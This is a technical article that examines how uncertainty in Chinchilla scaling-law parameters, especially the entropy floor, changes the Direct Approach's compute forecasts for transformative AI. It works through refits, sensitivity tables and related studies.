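With the published Chinchilla constants, the smaller gap requires 2 × 10^31 FLOP and the larger one 5 × 10^30. Liu puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so these requirements are between 240,000 and a million times as large.

An ideal judge would distinguish this model from a human scientist after about 105 tokens, or one short paragraph. The model would pass for human over a whole paper only because human judges are assumed to be 53 times slower. A larger slowdown factor lowers the compute requirement, but it also makes indistinguishability weaker evidence of competence, because the judge can then miss more evidence of the model's shortcomings in the text.

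Because the exponent 1/κ is about 6.5, small changes in any input have a large effect on the compute requirement. A tenfold increase in k raises the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude, so ten times the compute lengthens the text a model can sustain by only 42 per cent. The table gives the requirement in FLOP for a range of Epoch AI's inputs, with c set to 1.76. Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval for k runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

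| Length k (tokens) | s = 10 | s = 53 | s = 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10^33.1 | 10^28.4 | 10^23.6 |
| 5,600 (one paper) | 10^36.0 | 10^31.3 | 10^26.5 |
| 21,000 | 10^39.8 | 10^35.0 | 10^30.2 |
| 222,000 | 10^46.4 | 10^41.7 | 10^36.9 |

The row for 21,000 tokens matters because that is the median of Epoch AI's distribution for k. Its researchers anchored k to the length of one paper, but the median from their poll was nearly four papers. With s and k both at their medians, the requirement is about 10^35 FLOP, several thousand times the figure for a single paper. If s and k vary independently, the 80 per cent interval runs from about 10^26 to 10^44 FLOP, even with the scaling law known exactly.

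Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, ran Epoch AI's Python notebook with the original Chinchilla constants and got a similar median of about 10^36 FLOP. Its walkthrough of the method, *Now THIS is forecasting*, cautions that the notebook's assumptions differ somewhat from those of Epoch's published interactive model.

At the other extreme, the top right cell of the table shows less compute than Chinchilla's training used. Chinchilla did not transform the economy, so that combination of inputs must be wrong, and Epoch AI later adjusts its distribution to rule out such cases.

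### Liu's calculation

Liu applies the same method with rounder numbers. In this example, s is 10 and the judge stops at odds of 10 to 1, so c is ln 10, or 2.30. For a model to last 1,000 tokens, its reducible loss must be at most 10 × 2.30 / 1,000, or 0.023 nats per token. This gap is nearly the same as in the one-paper case above because the text is less than a fifth as long but Liu's judge is about five times as fast as Epoch's.

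GPT-4, with a reducible loss of about 0.14 nats, could write 170 tokens, or roughly 150 words, before a judge could tell its text from a human's. A typical paper of 4,000 words is 27 times as long, so a model that could write one would need 27^(1/0.153), or about 2 × 10^9, times GPT-4's compute, which is about 4 × 10^34 FLOP. Liu assumes that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, so the larger model would cost 2 × 10^16 dollars, or 200 years of world GDP. Liu concludes that the first artificial general intelligence will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT and will need something more, such as better data or a better architecture.

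The conclusion depends heavily on the slowdown factor. If the factor is 53, Epoch's median, instead of 10, a paper of 5,600 tokens needs about a million times GPT-4's compute. At Liu's prices that would cost $10 trillion, or about a tenth of annual world GDP. Liu's estimate of 5 to 14 is the only one here based on the behaviour of real judges, but it relies on a single game and several guesses.

Liu's last step also suggests a way to avoid estimating s, because the factor of 2 × 10^9 depends only on κ and the ratio of the two lengths. If an experimenter measured how much text trained judges need to identify an existing model, a forecaster could scale up from that length without knowing s, c or M. The forecast would still rely on κ and on s being the same for both models.

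### What kind of bound the result is

Epoch AI calls the compute requirement for given inputs a soft upper bound, because there may be a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than training a model to imitate human text. It thinks the bound is unlikely to exceed the true requirement by more than a few orders of magnitude as long as models of the current type remain dominant. Its interactive model scales the estimates down to allow for this overestimate. The figures assume that algorithms stay as efficient as they were in 2023.

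The bound holds only if the inputs are right. The calculated requirement is too low if people spot machine text more quickly than the poll's estimate, or if loss falls more slowly at large scale than the Chinchilla law predicts. Sempere describes the result more exactly as a forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed, conditional on the scaling law continuing to hold and the other assumptions not introducing too much error.

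Barnett and Besiroglu say that both the form of the scaling law and its constants are uncertain, but they think the choice of k may be a larger problem because for many tasks it rests on intuition alone. To improve that intuition, they suggest applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and comparing the predicted compute with what programs needed to master each game. Convergence Analysis found that raising the range for k tenfold in the interactive model moved its median arrival date from 2033 to 2057.

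### Why the floor cancels

The compute formula contains M, κ, k, s and c, but not E. In terms of total loss, the target is L* = E + s·c/k. The compute-optimal curve is L = E + M·C^(−κ). Setting the two equal puts E on both sides, and it drops out:

M·C^(−κ) = s·c/k.

If A, B, α and β stay the same, changing the floor therefore doesn't change the compute required. In the one-paper case with c at 1.76, floors of 1.59, 1.69 and 1.89 nats give target losses of 1.607, 1.707 and 1.907, and each target requires 2 × 10^31 FLOP. With a fixed loss target of 1.90, by contrast, raising the floor from 1.69 to 1.79 multiplied the compute required by 67.

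The cancellation works only if the target moves with the floor. Suppose a forecaster calculates the target as 1.707, treats that number as the definition of human-level loss, and later learns that the floor is 1.70 instead of 1.69. The gap shrinks from 0.0167 to 0.0067 nats, and the apparent compute requirement rises nearly 400-fold. If the floor turned out to be 1.71, the target would be unreachable. Because the target is so close to the floor, fixing it as a total loss makes the forecast extremely sensitive to small errors in the floor.

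Epoch AI's interactive model is consistent with this result. It has normal distributions for A and B, each with a standard deviation of 25, and for α and β, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, as well as lognormal distributions for k and s. It has none for E, which appears only in the formula for the scaling law. (The page gives the central value of A as 306, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues report 406.4. Convergence Analysis lists 406 with the same standard deviation, so 306 is probably a misprint. If Epoch really used it, the requirement would be a little under half as large.)

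The exponents α and β affect the one-paper requirement far more than E does. If both are one standard deviation higher and nothing else changes, the requirement falls from 10^31.3 to 10^27.0 FLOP. If both are one standard deviation lower, it rises to 10^37.3 FLOP.

The judge's evidence for identifying the model accumulates at L − H per token, where H is the entropy rate of the text. The calculation so far has used the reducible loss, L − E, for this divergence, which is correct only if the fitted floor E equals H. If E is higher than H, each token provides more evidence than the formula assumes.

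The floor also affects the forecast because Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E, A, B, α and β together from the same training runs. Sempere calls E a "dangling parameter" because a forecaster can estimate it only along with the others. Epoch's model leaves out this connection, since it uses separate distributions and has no setting for the floor. Raising α and β by 0.05 each shrinks Chinchilla's predicted gap above the floor from 0.25 to 0.06 nats, so the floor must rise to about 1.87 for the law to still predict Chinchilla's loss of 1.94. When Convergence Analysis ran the notebook with the constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, which has larger exponents and a floor 0.12 nats higher, the median compute requirement fell from about 10^36 to about 10^34 FLOP.

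## What a different floor does once the curve is refitted

The floor, E, drops out of the Direct Approach's compute formula only if A, B, α and β stay the same when E changes. In practice they can't, because the curve must still fit the total losses that laboratories have measured. A higher floor leaves less reducible loss at every measured point, so the other parameters have to change as well.

### Two measured losses and three floors

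Suppose a forecaster has two measurements on the compute-optimal curve, a loss of 2.580 nats per token at 10^20 FLOP and a loss of 1.9055 at 10^24. Both are close to what the published Chinchilla law predicts. If the floor is 1.69, the reducible losses are 0.890 and 0.2155, so multiplying compute by 10,000 divides the reducible loss by 4.1. If the floor is 1.79, they are 0.790 and 0.1155, and the same increase in compute divides the reducible loss by 6.8. Raising the floor subtracts 0.1 nats from both reducible losses, which is a much larger share of the smaller one, so the refitted curve has to fall towards its floor more steeply.

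Once the forecaster chooses E, the two measurements determine everything else. Writing L₁ and L₂ for the losses at C₁ and C₂,

κ = log[(L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E)] / log(C₂/C₁),

and the compute that brings the loss to within g nats of the floor is

C = C₂·((L₂ − E)/g)^(1/κ).

For a fixed loss target L*, g is L* − E. The table applies these formulas to a gap target of 0.02 nats, about the size of the Direct Approach's gap for one scientific paper, and to a fixed loss target of 1.80.

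| Assumed floor, E | Compute exponent, κ | Compute for a gap of 0.02 nats (FLOP) | Compute for a loss of 1.80 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.59 | 0.124 | 10^33.6 | 10^25.4 |
| 1.69 | 0.154 | 10^30.7 | 10^25.9 |
| 1.79 | 0.209 | 10^27.6 | 10^29.1 |

Raising the floor from its value in the first row to its value in the last cuts the requirement for the gap target by a factor of a million and increases the requirement for the fixed target nearly 5,000-fold. A forecaster who learns that the floor is higher than they thought should therefore move their forecast earlier if they use a gap target and later if they use a fixed loss.

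Raising the floor from 1.69 to 1.79 brings the gap target nearer for two reasons. First, the model at 10^24 FLOP is then 0.1155 nats above the floor instead of 0.2155, so it has less of the gap left to close. At the old exponent, this would lower the compute required from 10^30.7 to 10^28.9 FLOP. Second, the refitted curve has a steeper exponent, which lowers the requirement further, to 10^27.6 FLOP. Around a floor of 1.69, each hundredth of a nat added to the floor roughly halves the compute required.

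For the fixed target of 1.80, the steeper exponent only partly offsets the smaller gap. Raising the floor to 1.79 cuts the gap from 0.11 nats to 0.01. If M and κ kept their old values, as in the earlier fixed-target table, the requirement would be 10^32.7 FLOP. Refitting lowers it to 10^29.1. Refitting also reduces the effect of a lower floor: at 1.59, the requirement is 10^25.4 FLOP instead of 10^24.1. The earlier table therefore has the direction right but overstates how much an error in the floor changes a fixed-loss forecast.

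A higher floor delays the forecast whichever two measurements the curves are fitted to. Two curves of the form E + M·C^(−κ) with different floors can cross at most twice. If both pass through the same two measurements, they can't cross again, so beyond the second measurement the curve with the higher floor stays above the other and reaches any fixed loss later. At 10^26 FLOP, the three curves in the table predict losses of 1.768, 1.796 and 1.834, from lowest floor to highest. Between the two measurements the order is reversed, and at 10^22 FLOP the predictions are 2.149, 2.128 and 2.092. A third training run at 10^22 FLOP could help to tell the floors apart if its loss were accurate to about a hundredth of a nat.

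Real fits use dozens or hundreds of runs and don't pass exactly through any of them, but the trade-off remains. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) says the uncertainty in an estimated floor is coupled to the curve's amplitude and slope, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that an error in the floor can distort the exponents. In an example by Mlodozeniec and Frei, the fits that match the data almost as well as the best one form a long, curved region in which floor, amplitude and exponent vary together.

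### Leaving the floor out

Leaving out the floor is the same as setting E to zero, the extreme case of a floor that is too low. The two measurements above then give an exponent of 0.033, less than a quarter of the exponent when E is 1.69. The resulting curve reaches a loss of 1.80 at 10^24.8 FLOP, which is less compute than any curve in the table requires.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, measured the effect on six models from Pythia, a family of open language models, all trained on 300 billion tokens of the same text collection. They fitted loss against model size with and without a constant. Leaving out the constant changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error of the fit almost ten times as large. They expect the same problem in the exponent of 0.07 that Henighan and colleagues reported for language in 2020,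 which also came from a fit without a constant.

Because all six Pythia models saw the same amount of data, the constant in their fit estimates the Chinchilla law's E plus whatever loss the limited data adds. The exponent is also for model size instead of compute. The result still shows how much an exponent can change when a fit omits the floor, and why it is risky to combine an exponent from such a fit with a floor from another source. In the example with a floor of 1.69, the gap target is 6.7 orders of magnitude beyond the last measurement. Halving κ without changing the floor would double that distance to 13.4 orders of magnitude.

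Plotting L − E instead of total loss doesn't avoid the problem. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that this requires a very accurate value of E, especially near the floor, and that value usually has to come from the same fit.

### The Chinchilla refit

When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the published Chinchilla law in 2024, the floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82 and the other parameters also changed.

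Hoffmann and colleagues had not released a table of their training runs, so Besiroglu and colleagues extracted the data from the vector file of a figure that shows each run as a coloured dot. A dot's position gives the model's size and training compute, which together determine the number of training tokens. Its colour gives the loss to within about 0.01 nats, because the colour scale has only 256 steps. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs, then excluded five in which the model had very little data for its size and a loss up to 70 per cent higher than in other runs with similar compute.

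Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the same formula to the remaining 240 runs. They used the same measure of error as the original team, the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers. The numbers in parentheses in the table are standard errors, which they estimated by refitting the formula to random resamples of the runs. The last three rows are calculated from the parameters above them.

| | Original fit, unrounded | Refit, 240 runs | Refit with the five outliers |
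|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (125) | 463.3 (145) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| κ | 0.155 | 0.178 | 0.196 |
| Compute for a gap of 0.02 nats (FLOP) | 10^30.5 | 10^28.8 | 10^27.8 |
| Compute for a loss of 1.90 (FLOP) | 10^24.0 | 10^25.3 | 10^29.3 |

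As in the two-point example, the refit changes the two kinds of target in opposite directions. It cuts the compute required for a gap of 0.02 nats by a factor of about 60, but raises the compute required for a fixed loss of 1.90 by a factor of about 20. A fixed loss target of 1.80, which the original fit reaches at 10^25.9 FLOP, is below the new floor, so no amount of compute would reach it.

Including the five outliers among the 245 runs raises the floor to 1.89 and moves both requirements further in the same directions, changing the one for the gap target by a factor of ten. The last figure in the table is very rough because the target is only 0.01 nats above the floor, so rounding E to two decimals alone makes the figure uncertain by more than two orders of magnitude.

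The refit lowers the compute requirement more when the gap is narrower, by about 15-fold for a gap of 0.1 nats and about 190-fold for a gap of 0.005 nats. In the earlier one-paper case, where the gap is 0.0167 nats, the requirement falls from 2 × 10^31 FLOP under the rounded published constants to 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP.

The refit also lowers Liu's estimate of the compute needed for a model that could write a whole paper, from about 2 billion times GPT-4's to roughly 100 million times.

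### Why the two fits disagree

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes, one of which was rounding. The Chinchilla paper gives the exponent β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. Rounding it down makes the data term about 13 per cent too large for a run with 100 billion tokens.

The other cause was that the optimizer, the program that searches for the best parameters, stopped before it had found the best fit. An optimizer of this kind stops when further steps bring too little improvement. The original team had averaged the error over the training runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. The team confirmed this.

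Rounding the parameters caused most of the poor fit but had little effect on the forecast. The log-likelihood of the reconstructed data, a measure of how well a law fits, is 562 with the rounded parameters, 838 with the unrounded ones and 880 with the refit. Undoing the rounding therefore removes nearly nine tenths of the difference in fit, but it lowers the compute for a 0.02-nat gap only from 10^30.8 to 10^30.5 FLOP. The optimizer's early stop accounts for the small remaining difference in fit and for the 60-fold change.

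Along their compute-optimal curves, the original law (unrounded) and the refit agree to within about 0.01 nats from 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, roughly the range of compute in the original experiments. Beyond that range, the difference grows. The refit is 0.06 nats higher at 10^24 FLOP, and the difference approaches 0.12 nats, the gap between the two floors, as compute increases further.

The refit is preferable because it agrees with the two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues used, neither of which relied on the fitted formula. Those methods led them to train Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. For a model of that size, the refit also gives an optimal ratio of about 20, compared with about 70 under the original parameters.

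Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, tested whether errors in reading the figure could have caused the discrepancy. They decoded 115 runs from a different plot in the Chinchilla paper, which shows loss on an axis rather than as a colour. From these runs they estimated the exponent β/(α + β), which governs how fast the best model size grows with compute. They found about 0.50, in line with the refit's 0.51, with an interval more than forty times as wide as the 0.454 to 0.455 that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. An exponent of 0.50 means that β equals α, and α is close to 0.35 in both the original fit and the refit. This suggests a β near 0.35, much closer to the refit's value than to the original fit's 0.28.

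The compute exponent is less certain. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to the same 240 reconstructed runs and got the same floor of 1.8172 and the same κ of 0.178. They then replaced the formula with a small neural network trained to predict loss from model size and data. Its mean squared error on held-out runs was about half the formula's, and the compute-optimal curve they derived from it had an exponent of 0.16, close to the original 0.155. If the exponent were 0.16 and the refit's floor and loss at 10^21 FLOP were correct, getting within 0.02 nats of the floor would take 10^29.7 FLOP instead of 10^28.8. About half of the 60-fold reduction, in orders of magnitude, therefore depends on the Chinchilla formula having the right shape.

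### Which parameters changed the forecast

All five parameters changed in the refit, so attributing the lower requirement to the floor alone would be misleading. Substituting the refitted parameters into the original law in stages shows where the reduction came from.

The data term accounts for nearly all of the change. Replacing only B and β, which describe the loss from limited data, lowers the requirement for a 0.02-nat gap by 1.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.1 for replacing only A and α, which describe the loss from limited model size.

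Within the data term, the changes in B and β have opposite effects on the requirement. Changing β alone to 0.3658 would lower it by 3.6 orders of magnitude, from 10^30.5 to 10^27.0 FLOP. The fivefold increase in B then raises it by 1.9 orders of magnitude. With a steeper exponent, B must be larger for the law to still predict the high losses of small runs. Because B and β can offset each other in this way, many pairs of values give almost the same losses in the range of the data, so B has a large standard error.

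The floor still matters, because the higher floor and the steeper exponent come from the same adjustment. The two-point method gives a rough check. One of the Chinchilla experiments used compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. If the curve keeps the original law's losses at those two budgets but the floor rises to 1.8172, the exponent becomes 0.184, and reaching a 0.02-nat gap takes 10^28.4 FLOP. The actual refit gives 0.178 and 10^28.8 FLOP, so raising the floor while holding those two losses fixed comes close to reproducing the refit's steeper slope.

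### Rerunning Epoch's model

When Convergence Analysis reran Epoch AI's notebook with the refitted constants, it also obtained arrival dates for transformative AI. (It used the notebook because the interactive model did not let users edit the scaling law.)

| Scaling law in the notebook | Median compute required (FLOP) | Median arrival date | Probability by 2030 | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
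| Original | 10^36 | 2054 | 10% | 43% |
| Refit, 240 runs | 10^34 | 2044 | 19% | 62% |
| Refit with the five outliers | 10^33 | 2040 | 24% | 69% |

The median date becomes ten years earlier even though the floor is higher, as expected for a gap target from the two-point example. The size of the change is also plausible. With k and s at the medians of Epoch's published distributions, the gap is about 0.0045 nats, and the refit lowers the requirement from 10^35.0 to 10^32.4 FLOP. The notebook's medians fall by about two orders of magnitude, which is consistent with this drop of 2.6 because they are rounded to whole orders and use somewhat different inputs.

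The direction of the shift deserves more weight than the dates. With the original scaling law, the interactive model had a median of 2033, more than twenty years earlier than the notebook's. Convergence Analysis considers the interactive model the more faithful version of the Direct Approach and offers the rerun only as a rough indication of how its forecast might change.

The rerun also changed the parameters' standard errors. For α, the standard error fell from 0.05 in the original inputs to 0.02 in the refit. For β, Convergence Analysis lists 0.05 in the refit, but the May 2024 version of the paper by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 0.02. The probabilities for 2030 and 2050 therefore reflect changes in both the central values and the spread of the inputs.

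Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has separate distributions for A, B, α and β. If the model draws them independently, some of its simulated scaling laws are inconsistent with the training runs. For example, raising α and β by one standard deviation each, with A and B at their published values, lowered the one-paper requirement to 10^27.0 FLOP. But that law predicts that loss falls by only 0.24 nats between 10^20 and 10^24 FLOP, while the published law predicts 0.69. Changing the floor can't fix this, because it shifts the loss at both compute levels by the same amount.

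Some of the spread in Epoch's compute requirement therefore comes from combinations of parameters that the data already rule out. A forecaster could avoid them by drawing all five parameters together from the same refit. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to 4,000 random resamples of the runs, and each refit pairs a high floor with the exponents and coefficients that were fitted alongside it.

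## How precisely training runs determine the floor

The largest of the Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered used about 10^22 FLOP. On their refitted curve, a compute-optimal model with that budget is still 0.32 nats above the floor, sixteen times the 0.02-nat gap in the one-paper case. Since no run comes near the floor, a forecaster has to infer its height from how the curve bends as loss falls. Small errors in the measured losses can change that bend considerably.

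### From three losses to a floor

Suppose three runs lie on the compute-optimal curve, each with the same multiple of the previous run's compute, and their losses are L₁, L₂ and L₃ from smallest run to largest. Only one floor fits all three exactly:

E = L₃ − (L₂ − L₃)² / [(L₁ − L₂) − (L₂ − L₃)].

The formula's denominator is the difference between two successive drops in loss, which measures how much the curve bends. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, the losses at 10^19, 10^20.5 and 10^22 FLOP are 2.927, 2.417 and 2.141 nats per token, and the formula returns the refit's floor of 1.817. If the middle loss is 0.01 nats too high, the formula returns 1.761, and if it is 0.01 too low, 1.864, so the error in the floor is about five times the error in the measurement. The compute needed to get within 0.02 nats of the floor rises from 10^28.8 FLOP to 10^29.9 in the first case and falls to 10^27.9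 in the second.

The reconstructed Chinchilla losses are accurate only to about 0.01 nats. Using 240 runs averages out much of this noise, but the refit's standard error for the floor is still 0.03 nats, or 0.044 if the five outliers stay in, and both are larger than the 0.02-nat gap. If a forecaster set the target as a total loss of 1.837 (the refit's floor plus 0.02) and the error in the floor were normally distributed, the target would have about a one in four chance of being below the true floor and therefore unreachable.

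A gap target avoids that problem, but the rest of the curve is still uncertain. The table shows curves with the floor moved by one and two standard errors and the other parameters adjusted so that every curve has the same loss at 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP.

| Floor, E | Loss at 10^20.5 FLOP | Loss at 10^28 FLOP | Compute for a gap of 0.02 nats (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.757 | 2.427 | 1.799 | 10^30.0 |
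| 1.787 | 2.422 | 1.821 | 10^29.4 |
| 1.817 | 2.417 | 1.845 | 10^28.8 |
| 1.847 | 2.411 | 1.869 | 10^28.2 |
| 1.877 | 2.404 | 1.894 | 10^27.6 |

One standard error either way changes the loss in the middle of the data by only about 0.006 nats but makes a 15-fold difference to the compute requirement. Two standard errors either way make a more than 200-fold difference.

### Fits that match the runs equally well

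A standard error describes how far the best fit would move with a different sample of runs. In October 2026, Mlodozeniec and Frei instead examined how much laws can differ while fitting the same set of runs almost equally well.

The usual procedure starts a local search from many points on a grid and keeps the best-fitting scaling law it finds. It can miss a better law, and it discards laws that fit almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei instead search the whole range of possible parameters. They first replace each amplitude with the size of its term at the smallest run, and each exponent α with e^(−α), so that raising any parameter never lowers the predicted loss of any run.

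The algorithm then divides the parameter range into boxes. Because of the rewriting, the lowest and highest corners of a box give the lowest and highest loss that any law inside it can predict for a given run. If the measured loss is outside those limits, every law in the box is off by at least the distance to the nearer limit. Adding up these distances across runs gives a lower bound on the fitting error of any law in the box. The algorithm discards any box whose lower bound is higher than the error of the best law found so far, halves the most promising of the rest, and repeats until no remaining box could improve on the best law by more than a chosen tolerance. Variants of the search find all the laws within the tolerance, or the highest and lowest losses that such laws predict at a larger scale.

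Mlodozeniec and Frei applied this to four published sets of runs:

- 123 Chinchilla runs, with up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP each;
- 133 runs that Meta used to plan Llama 3, with up to 10^22 FLOP;
- 81 runs from Delphi, an open suite of models, with up to 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP;
- 149 runs from an Apple study, with up to 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

The usual procedure, run from a grid of 3,125 starting points similar to the one Hoffmann and colleagues used, produced fitting errors 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei then looked for other laws that fitted at least as well as the usual result, and compared the most optimistic and most pessimistic at 300 times the largest run's compute. To reach the same loss, the pessimistic law needed 14 to 146 times as much compute as the optimistic one, depending on the set.

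Those factors could be too small, because Mlodozeniec and Frei used a local search for this step. A guaranteed search over five parameters at such tight tolerances required too much computation. The factors also reflect the quality of the usual fit, not only ambiguity. Where that fit is far from the best one, other laws can easily match it, and a better optimizer would rule some of them out.

Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten synthetic losses at compute levels between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, with 2 per cent noise, from a curve designed to be ambiguous. They found two laws whose fitting errors differed by less than 0.12 per cent, both within 1 per cent of the proven optimum. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, one law implied that reaching the same loss would take 74.6 times as much compute as the other did.

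The example also shows that the true curve can lie outside the whole range of good fits. All laws within 1 per cent of the optimum predict a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but the formula that generated the data gives 0.045. That formula has no floor, only a power law that becomes shallower partway through. A law with a single exponent can reproduce that bend only by adding a floor. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* finds the same effect in simulated error rates. When the true floor was zero, the fitted floor could account for as much as 98 per cent of the remaining error, depending on the shape of the curve. The paper compares this to a known problem in medical statistics, where a trial that follows patients for a limited time can't establish what fraction are permanently cured.

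The 14-fold to 146-fold differences apply to a fixed loss. For a target defined as a gap above the entropy floor, the ranking of the scaling laws tends to reverse, and the extrapolation is far longer. Three hundred times the compute of the largest of the 123 Chinchilla runs is about 10^24 FLOP, but the refit puts the 0.02-nat gap at 20 million times the compute of that largest run.

### Floors that change with the formula

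All these fits assume that the Chinchilla law has the right form. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested a slightly more general one:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

Setting k to 1 gives the Chinchilla law, in which the benefit of more data doesn't depend on the size of the model. If k is below 1, more data helps a large model more than a small one. Videau and colleagues estimated k at 0.31 on their own grid of 134 runs and at 0.41 on Farseer, a set of 404 runs by another team.

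The new exponent changed the floor far more than the apparent precision of the fits would suggest. On the team's own grid, the Chinchilla law gave a floor of 1.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 across five refits to different subsets of the runs, while the general law gave 1.14. On Farseer, the floor fell from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the text is almost perfectly predictable, because k and E can compensate for each other. A k below 1 makes the reducible loss fall more slowly at large scale, which leaves less of the curve's flattening to attribute to the floor. None of their runs is large enough to separate the two effects.

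The choice between the two laws greatly changes the compute needed to reach a gap target. With the coefficients for the team's own grid, both laws predict a loss of about 2.67 for a compute-optimal model at 10^20 FLOP, but the compute exponent, kαβ/(α+β), is 0.162 under the Chinchilla law and 0.105 under the general one. Getting within 0.02 of each law's own floor takes roughly 10^30 FLOP under the Chinchilla law and 10^38 under the general one. For a fixed loss of 2.0, the Chinchilla law instead requires more compute, 10^23.5 FLOP compared with 10^22.4. The published coefficients are rounded, so the two gap figures could be off by an order of magnitude, but they differ by about eight.

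A forecaster can't simply dismiss the higher figure. On three test runs at about 10^22 FLOP, well beyond the data used for fitting, the general law's average error was 0.70 per cent, compared with 5.17 per cent for the Chinchilla law. The evidence is weaker on the Chinchilla measurements themselves, where k is about 0.77, the two laws predict about equally well, and the floor falls only from 1.91 to 1.85. That 0.06-nat change is still three times the 0.02-nat gap.

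Barkeshli and colleagues found another sign that the Chinchilla formula is too simple. They fitted a separate curve of loss against data for each model size in the reconstructed runs, which cut the mean squared error to about a sixth of the joint formula's. The data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 across sizes, while the joint formula has a single data exponent with a standard error of 0.02. The separate curves were bound to fit somewhat better because they have many more parameters, but the variation in the exponent suggests that this standard error is too small to cover errors in the formula.

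### Fitting differences between runs

If the floor is so hard to estimate, one option is to leave it out of the fit. Videau and colleagues compare pairs of runs in which one used at least as many parameters and at least as much data as the other, and reached a lower loss. Both losses contain the same E, so subtracting one from the other removes it. For the Chinchilla law,

L_j − L_i = (A/N_j^α + B/D_j^β) − (A/N_i^α + B/D_i^β).

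They fit A, B, α and β to these differences, then subtract the fitted reducible loss from each measured loss and take the median of the results as the floor.

For the Chinchilla law, this improved predictions for test runs with both larger models and more data than the runs used in the fit. The average error fell from 2.46 to 0.79 per cent on Farseer and from 5.17 to 3.67 per cent on the team's own grid. However, the error on Farseer for runs with more data but not larger models rose from 1.98 to 2.61 per cent, and predictions from the general law with the extra exponent k didn't consistently improve. On a loss of about 2.1, the remaining 3.67 per cent error is nearly 0.08, which is four times the gap used as a target.

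This method offers no advantage for a gap-target forecast, even though the forecast's compute formula doesn't contain E. The formula does contain the amplitude and exponent of the reducible loss, which are uncertain for the same reason as the floor. The earlier curves with floors of 1.59, 1.69 and 1.79 all fall by 0.6745 nats between 10^20 and 10^24 FLOP, so that difference can't distinguish between them. Yet reaching a 0.02-nat gap takes anywhere from 10^27.6 to 10^33.6 FLOP, depending on the curve. A third run would help, but it would help just as much in an ordinary fit.

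With least squares and every possible pair of runs, the two methods are identical. For any choice of exponents and amplitudes, the best floor is the average loss left after subtracting the reducible terms, and removing that average has the same effect as taking all the differences. The method of Videau and colleagues gives different answers because it selects certain pairs and weights them differently. They acknowledge that this makes the runs at the edges of the grid count for more, which partly compensates for the Chinchilla law's poor fit there. The improvement is useful, but it comes from weighting the existing runs better and adds no information about the curve closer to the floor.

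### Repeated samples and badly tuned small models

Small runs need little enough compute that researchers can repeat the whole experiment. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted several scaling laws, each to an independent sample of 128 runs on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely. Lourie and colleagues conclude that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the curve begins to level off.

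The way Lourie and colleagues fitted the floor affected which of two versions of the transformer looked like the better choice. The versions differ in where they place the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. When each version had its own fitted floor, the one with normalization after each block appeared to win at very large scale, but when both shared a floor, the other stayed ahead. Lourie and colleagues preferred the second result, partly because the version it favored also scaled better across the sizes they had tested.

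They also found a source of error that more repetition wouldn't remove. Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as learning rate. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations, a scaling law was visible but imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models are easier to tune, so a limited search leaves the smallest models with the most excess loss.

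According to the three-run formula, poor tuning of small models would bias the estimated floor upwards. If it makes the loss at 10^19 FLOP 0.05 nats too high and the other two losses are correct, the estimated floor rises from 1.817 to 1.874, and the exponent rises too. The estimated compute needed to get within 0.02 nats of the floor then falls from 10^28.8 to 10^27.5 FLOP, making a gap-target forecast about twenty times too optimistic.

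### Drawing the parameters together

A probabilistic forecast has to represent this uncertainty as a range of possible scaling laws. Epoch AI's model has separate distributions for A, B, α and β. The table shows the effect of moving the exponents α and β one standard deviation (0.05) from their central values while keeping A and B at their published values.

| α, β | Fall in loss from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP (nats) | Compute for a 0.02-nat gap, drawn separately (FLOP) | Floor after rematching | Compute for a 0.02-nat gap after rematching (FLOP) |
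|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.28 (central) | 0.85 | 10^30.8 | 1.69 | 10^30.8 |
| 0.39, 0.33 | 0.32 | 10^26.6 | 1.79 | 10^28.9 |
| 0.39, 0.23 | 1.16 | 10^32.6 | 1.65 | 10^31.6 |
| 0.29, 0.33 | 0.82 | 10^30.6 | 1.69 | 10^30.7 |
| 0.29, 0.23 | 2.20 | 10^36.7 | 1.54 | 10^33.5 |

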